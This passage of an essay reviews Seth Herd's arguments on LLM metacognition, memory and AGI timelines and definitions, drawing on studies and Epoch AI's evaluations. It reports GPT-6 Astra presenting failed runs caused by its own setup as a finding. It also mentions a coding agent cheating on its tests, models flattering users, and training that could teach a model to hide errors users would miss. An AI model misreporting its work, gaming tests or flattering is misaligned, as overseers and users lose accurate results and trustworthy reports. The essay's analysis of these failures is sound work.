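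de Langis and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave the strategy away: keep the rule after a correct answer and try a different one after a mistake. Someone who followed this mechanically would make about two mistakes per rule on average, and so would score at least 80 percent. No model got above 53 percent, even among the reasoning models. So the models' trouble wasn't only in discovering a strategy, since they had one in the context window and still didn't apply it card after card.

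Written reasoning mostly solved the models' difficulty with the middle-letter task. When the surrounding letters conflicted with the middle one, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47 percent, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 91 percent. But the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens or more on a task people do in half a second, and used just as many when all the letters called for the same response. On the card task, they often failed to finish reasoning within 30,000 tokens. One model wrote "But maybe the rule changed?" right after noting that its last answer had been correct.

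These models were small or old, and the researchers ran the larger ones in compressed form. The results are good evidence that a large working memory doesn't by itself produce control, but they are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would sort cards.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Some questions can't be answered as asked. A model told only that apples cost two dollars each can't work out how much Ana spent on them, so it should ask how many she bought. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 then-frontier models on 20 datasets that included questions with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training for reasoning made models worse at it, by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science.

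One likely reason is the way training scores answers. Suppose a match with the answer key earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, including "I can't tell". A guess with probability *p* of matching then earns *p* points on average, so a model never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, guessing scores better than declining only when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

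Herd points out that several of the models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a confident answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to state this in their answers.

Zhang and colleagues had found the same for correct answers in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). When they used their classifier to decide when a model should stop reasoning, the model used fewer tokens and was no less accurate. Without the classifier, the model kept reasoning after its internal activity indicated that it had the correct answer.

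Herd compares these signals to those in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds to conflict and error. In people, related circuits learn to stop an action or thought that is likely to turn out badly. The classifier was less reliable on unfamiliar topics, much as people judge their own answers more accurately in fields they know.

All three papers appeared between April and August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues worked with early open reasoning models. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 24 percent figure in particular may no longer hold.

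### Current models on real work

For newer models, some of the best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results from November for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Fable averaged 82 percent against that standard and Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

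*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the previous month of how this can go wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher who saw that many blank results would suspect the setup first. Astra had the 22 percent figure but didn't go back and check the setup.

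Herd's account would lead us to expect this, but other explanations are possible. A model may stop at its first attempt because its developer trained it to use little compute. It also lacks the job experience of Epoch's staff, which is a problem of memory. People overrate their own work too, so models differ from people in this respect only if they do it more.

### Will ordinary training close the gap?

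Reasoning models have learned some habits of checking from reinforcement learning, so perhaps developers only need to do more of that training. One reader of *Human-like metacognitive skills* argued that the early rounds of reinforcement learning mostly changed how often models used skills they already had, and that far more training should improve the skills themselves.

Herd partly agrees. He cites a loose consensus that reinforcement learning mainly selects among behaviours a model learned from text and seldom builds new ones. If the text has few examples of managing thought, there is less to select from. But he grants that selection can assemble complex skills from simple steps, and he would be glad if ordinary training were enough. In a November 2025 comment, he also raises a doubt about data, since a model, unlike a person, doesn't direct its own learning and depends on the tasks its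 developers prepare.

Language models check their own work most on tasks where they can verify the answer, which fits the idea that they learned to check from rewards for verified answers. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. More of the same training should help with code and mathematics, but it gives a model little practice in judging whether a research plan is worth following.

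Developers could also train these habits deliberately. Herd cites *Double-Checker* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeated the same error when criticising their own work. A little training on critiques and repeated revision produced large gains on hard mathematics. This is encouraging, but mathematics is again a subject with checkable answers.

Herd also cares about metacognition because he fears that people will use AI for alignment research and accept "slop", his word for convincing but wrong output. Models make this worse by agreeing with their users too readily. He thinks better metacognition would catch more of these errors, and might also keep a model's conduct consistent. For example, a coding agent about to cheat on its tests could notice that cheating goes against most of its training and instructions. But he adds that if the agent's values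 were bad, the same skills would make it more consistently bad.

Another reader doubted that lack of skill is the reason models produce slop. Training often rewards answers that please people, and a flattering error can be rewarded as highly as a correct answer. The reader predicted that better metacognition alone would greatly reduce slop in coding but hardly change it in conversation. Herd called this an excellent point and accepted that the cause of the flattery would remain, however capable the model was. He replied that companies using AI to do work need correct answers more than pleasing ones. He expects developers to train for both, and he hopes that habits learned in coding will carry over to conversation, because much of metacognition is general.

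That hope is the weakest part of his reply. The signals that Zhang and colleagues found carried over only partly to new topics, and the models that Kargupta and colleagues studied checked their work far more on well-defined problems than on dilemmas. Even a model that could reliably detect its own errors would need an incentive to admit them. If users reward confidence, training could teach it to correct only the mistakes users would notice.

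## How soon the gaps might close, and what should count as AGI

Anyone preparing for more capable agents needs some idea of whether developers will fix the agents' memory and self-control next year or in the 2030s. Herd argues across three posts (April 2023, November 2023 and September 2024) that it could happen quickly.

### The argument for a jump

Herd's first premise, from his November 2023 essay *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"*, is that language models already have the parts. In his April 2023 post on scaffolds, he wrote that GPT-4, then the leading model, was better than people at fast, automatic thinking. He thought it mainly needed slow, deliberate thinking.

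The second premise, which Herd stated in his September 2024 post *Real AGI*, is that adding each missing capacity looked relatively easy compared with developing a language model. He had given an economic reason in April 2023. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone with access to one can write a new scaffold for it, so individuals and small companies could contribute too.

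Third, he thinks the capacities strengthen each other. The April 2023 post gives the example of an agent that fails to order a hairbrush. With executive function, it can ask itself which part of the task went wrong. If the order form was the problem, it can search its episodic memory for similar websites. If it couldn't find a hairbrush at all, it can search for times when someone used another name for one. The agent needs the diagnosis to know what to search for, and the diagnosis would be much less useful without a memory.

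Herd concludes from these premises that progress could come as a jump. The November essay compares this to human evolution, where he suspects that active understanding helped put *Homo sapiens* far ahead of its immediate ancestors. The comparison is weak evidence, because language and the ability to pass on knowledge could also explain that lead, and language models already have a lot of both.

A better argument is that steady progress on the skills a task requires can look sudden to someone who sees only finished tasks. Suppose a task requires an agent to recall the right fact, reason correctly from it and catch its own mistakes, and suppose it succeeds at each half the time, independently of the others. It then completes the task 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of the time. If its success rate on each part rises to 90 percent, it completes the task 73 percent of the time.

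But if two parts reach 90 percent and the third is stuck at 20, the agent succeeds only 16 percent of the time. So the third premise also predicts disappointing results for as long as one capacity lags, which is roughly what happened with AutoGPT and similar agents. It doesn't predict when the last capacity will catch up.

### Objections from his readers

In a comment on *Real AGI*, a reader asked why combining all these abilities should be easier than building a language model, when their intuition was that it would be much harder. Herd replied that the language model already provides most of each ability. He cited OpenAI's o1, then a new reasoning model, as a sign that reasoning had followed easily once models were good enough. He wasn't sure that reflection was a separate ability, since it is just a system applying its intelligence to its own thinking. He added that models could already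 choose subgoals, though they needed to get better at it.

A related objection was that engineers are bad at designing minds out of parts and succeed instead by training systems with few assumptions about their structure. On this view, the connections between subsystems would have to be learned, which would be a bottleneck, and a single trained system might reach AGI first. Herd had worked on two major projects that joined components of cognitive architectures, and he agreed that it had been "a nightmare". But he thought LLMs changed the situation because a component with some general intelligence can work out how to use the others.

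Some evidence for this already existed in 2023. The April post describes HuggingGPT, a system in which a language model chose among other AI models by reading their descriptions. Although not every request succeeded, the language model could use the other models after being given between one and 40 examples of correctly formatted requests, much less than joining software components used to require.

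On reasoning, though, the objector came closer to what happened, since training improved it more than scripts did. Herd's April post had allowed for this, saying that the continued development of large models might eclipse scaffolds.

The objector also said that agency is more than sequence prediction and "a few hacks", thought that five years was too soon, and wasn't convinced that LLM agents were useful for anything. Herd answered "Me either!" but said he was convinced they would be, and he was right. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how quickly opinion changed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make agents really work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

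The second premise is hardest to check for episodic memory. Herd wrote in 2024 that more humanlike episodic memory was relatively straightforward to build, but he declined to explain why because that would mean explaining how to build it. On his LessWrong profile, he says he has worried since about 2004 about how AI developers might apply his research, and has become increasingly reluctant to publish his full theories.

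One reader pointed out that if other people were about to release the same idea, as Herd expected, his silence would gain only a few months. Herd agreed, but thought that even a small delay could matter. He feared a tighter race, with many AGIs arriving at around the same time.

That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but readers have only his word that the problem is easy. The 2026 continual learning benchmark gives his claim little support, since dedicated memory systems often did no better on it than a plain history. Perhaps nobody tried Herd's idea, or it proved harder than he thought.

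### How his predictions have done

In November 2023 Herd found it "entirely plausible" that GPT-5 or GPT-6 could carry out the cycle of testing and repairing a concept, given better episodic memory, sensory networks, and coded or learned routines for ordering thoughts. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2 Astra, so both models now exist.

Models gained the routines, mostly by learning. Memory has improved least, since agents still depend heavily on notes and long contexts. Recent models can carry out the cycle, but not reliably, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it misread its pilot experiment at Epoch AI. The prediction was about right, but a prediction that something "might" work under three conditions is hard to get wrong.

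Herd was bolder about o1, saying in the comments under *Real AGI* that it wouldn't quite be an AGI in his full sense but was "going to be close". That was too optimistic, since much stronger models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff more than two years later.

Some gaps have closed very quickly, however. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. This is fairly close to what Herd means by exploring a concept. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's model reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

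The difference between Astra's two scores is some of the best evidence for Herd's second premise, because changing the software around the same model raised its score by almost 30 points. But adapting a setup to one known test is easier than making it work in general. The puzzles also leave out much of what is difficult for agents, such as remembering a lesson for months or deciding whether a research question is worth asking. Fable and Astra did well on the puzzles in the same month they fell short on Epoch's tasks.

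In February 2026, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* predicted that near-future models would probably narrow or close the gap in metacognition. Some narrowing is very likely. Closing the gap is a much stronger claim, and nothing in Epoch's results suggests that the gap has closed yet.

### Forecasts that disagree

In *Outside of job losses, narrow AI will be mostly beneficial*, Herd (2023) expected AGI in 3 to 15 years, or between 2026 and 2038. In September 2024 he said that five years was "well within" his timeline but that it could take longer. He added that a good share of safety researchers should prepare for the shortest realistic case, whether or not it is the most likely, because it would leave them the least time.

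Two forecasts from June 2025 give different dates for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gave 2032 as his median date. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could outdo the best human programmers, research would speed up so much that breakthroughs that seem likely to come in 2032 would instead arrive in the same year AI reached that level.

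Herd expects a single agent to improve suddenly when its memory, reasoning and self-control start to support each other, while Kokotajlo expects a jump because AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. That speedup could happen even if the capacities didn't strengthen each other. One of Herd's readers combined the two ideas, pointing out that people who get close to a full AGI can use what they have built to complete it.

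Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, when his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published a model of AI progress, he expected an "automated coder" in late 2029. This is AI good enough at coding that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Three months later, he had moved his median to mid-2028.

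In June 2026 Herd and his co-authors published a small survey of AI safety researchers. Nine respondents let them report their answers, and most questions got fewer than nine answers. Five of seven put the chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years below 50 percent, and three of those five put it below 30 percent. One respondent who said 40 percent would have said 65 if working prototypes counted. Another expected it to take 10 to 15 years. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart, so even this small sample shows that informed people have not reached a consensus.

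Four of six respondents also thought that the first transformative AI would probably be a continual learner. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that could do, on its own, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earn more than half of all wages. Elsewhere in the same series, Herd and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that major advances may not need a breakthrough in continual learning. That softens his 2024 position, which made learning part of the definition of AGI, although the two are compatible if notes and long contexts turn out to provide enough learning.

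These forecasts are for different events. Patel's date is for an AI that learns a job, the automated coder replaces one profession, and the survey's definition covers the whole labour market. If a newspaper calls all of them "AGI", some of the disagreement about dates will come from people predicting different things.

### Why Herd wanted another word

In the 2023 essay, Herd complained that "AGI" causes the same confusion about danger. He says the term originally implied agency and the capacity for self-improvement, since a fully general intelligence could teach itself to do anything. Then economists, pundits and technologists began using it for AI that can do many things, and they often assumed such AI would remain a tool. Now one expert can say that AGI threatens humanity, meaning an agent, while another says it doesn't, meaning a very good question-answering service. Herd worried that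 policymakers would cite whichever expert suited them.

His history is about half right. In their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin did include self-understanding, "autonomous self-control" and learning to solve new problems. But they also said that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. Two years earlier, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed judging human-level AI by whether it could automate most of what people do for pay. So the economists didn't replace an agreed meaning of AGI.

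Herd preferred introducing a new term to fighting over the meaning of "AGI", since he thought such fights usually fail and create enemies. He chose "sapience" because it suggests understanding and self-awareness, and because science fiction already uses it for intelligent species other than humans. It also recalls *Homo sapiens*, which took over the world and wiped out many other species without malice.

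Herd considered several alternatives in a footnote. "Superintelligence" sounded too distant and didn't firmly imply agency. He found "self-aware agentic AGI" clumsy. He thought "agentic AGI" might do, but it left out active understanding and learning. "Parahuman AI" sounded too much like a copy of a human.

Ten months later, *Real AGI* instead defined AGI as "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", or (R)REAL. Reasoning here means being able to think longer to get a more accurate answer. An autonomous system acts without close direction and invents new subgoals, and "entity" is meant to suggest a whole mind rather than a component. Herd put the title in quotation marks to show that he was defining a term, not announcing what AGI really is. Even so, he was trying to reclaim the old term, which was close to what he had warned against in 2023. He had also changed his mind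 about "parahuman" and now listed it among the terms he liked.

The list is more useful than the term "sapience". Calling a system sapient means assuming that understanding, self-awareness and agency come together, an assumption that is the least convincing part of the 2023 essay. With a list, people can check each item separately and disagree about one without disputing the others.

Some of Herd's readers didn't want a new term at all. One, commenting on the 2023 essay, thought people should describe more exactly who does what. Instead of saying that AI designs cities, for example, they could say that city planners use a machine learning system to analyse surveys about which streets are safest. The reader thought this precision would ease some of the fear of robots taking over. Herd replied that he disliked jargon too, but that explaining the distinction every time was cumbersome, and that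 he was concerned with what AI would do later. The reader's advice works well for a planner using a piece of software, but less well for an agent that has been running for a week and chose most of its own steps.

In a comment on *Real AGI*, another reader found the definition coherent but advised Herd to drop the term "AGI" because it already had too many competing definitions. The reader pointed out that Holden Karnofsky had made discussion clearer by switching to "transformative AI".

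### One agent under several definitions

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues try to settle what counts as AGI by comparing an AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and working memory, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. A model could keep that zero and still reach 90 percent, so a high total wouldn't rule out a gap that Herd considers central. The ten abilities also don't include agency.

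In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues went further, arguing in a *Nature* essay that AGI is already here. They accept that language models don't set their own goals, but deny that intelligence requires it. In their view, an oracle that answers correctly whenever someone asks it a question would also be intelligent. Herd could agree with all of this and still say that the oracle isn't the kind of AI that worries him.

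Take Claude Fable 5.2 running in a coding agent that keeps notes between sessions. Whether it is an AGI depends heavily on whose definition one uses:

| Definition | Is the agent an AGI, or its equivalent? |
|---|---|
| Capable in many domains (the loose usage) | Yes. |
| Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues | Yes, and it would be without the scaffold. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not if it scores zero on storing memories, as GPT-5 did. |
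| Nilsson's standard: automates most paid work | No. |
| Herd's "sapience" (2023) | Partly. It can test its ideas and pursue a goal, but unreliably. |
| Herd's "real AGI" (2024) | Borderline. It depends on what counts as learning. |

The last verdict, whether the agent meets Herd's definition, is the hardest to reach. The agent reasons, can examine its own work and picks its own subgoals. In 2024 Herd credited language model agents with "one and a fraction" of his four kinds of human learning. The fraction was episodic memory, which has since improved with better notes. If the agent must also turn repeated experience into general knowledge and habits, as people do, it doesn't qualify, because its weights stay the same across sessions. If written notes are enough, it may already qualify, although it still makes mistakes that a careful new employee wouldn't. Herd lists the required capacities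 but doesn't say how good each one has to be.
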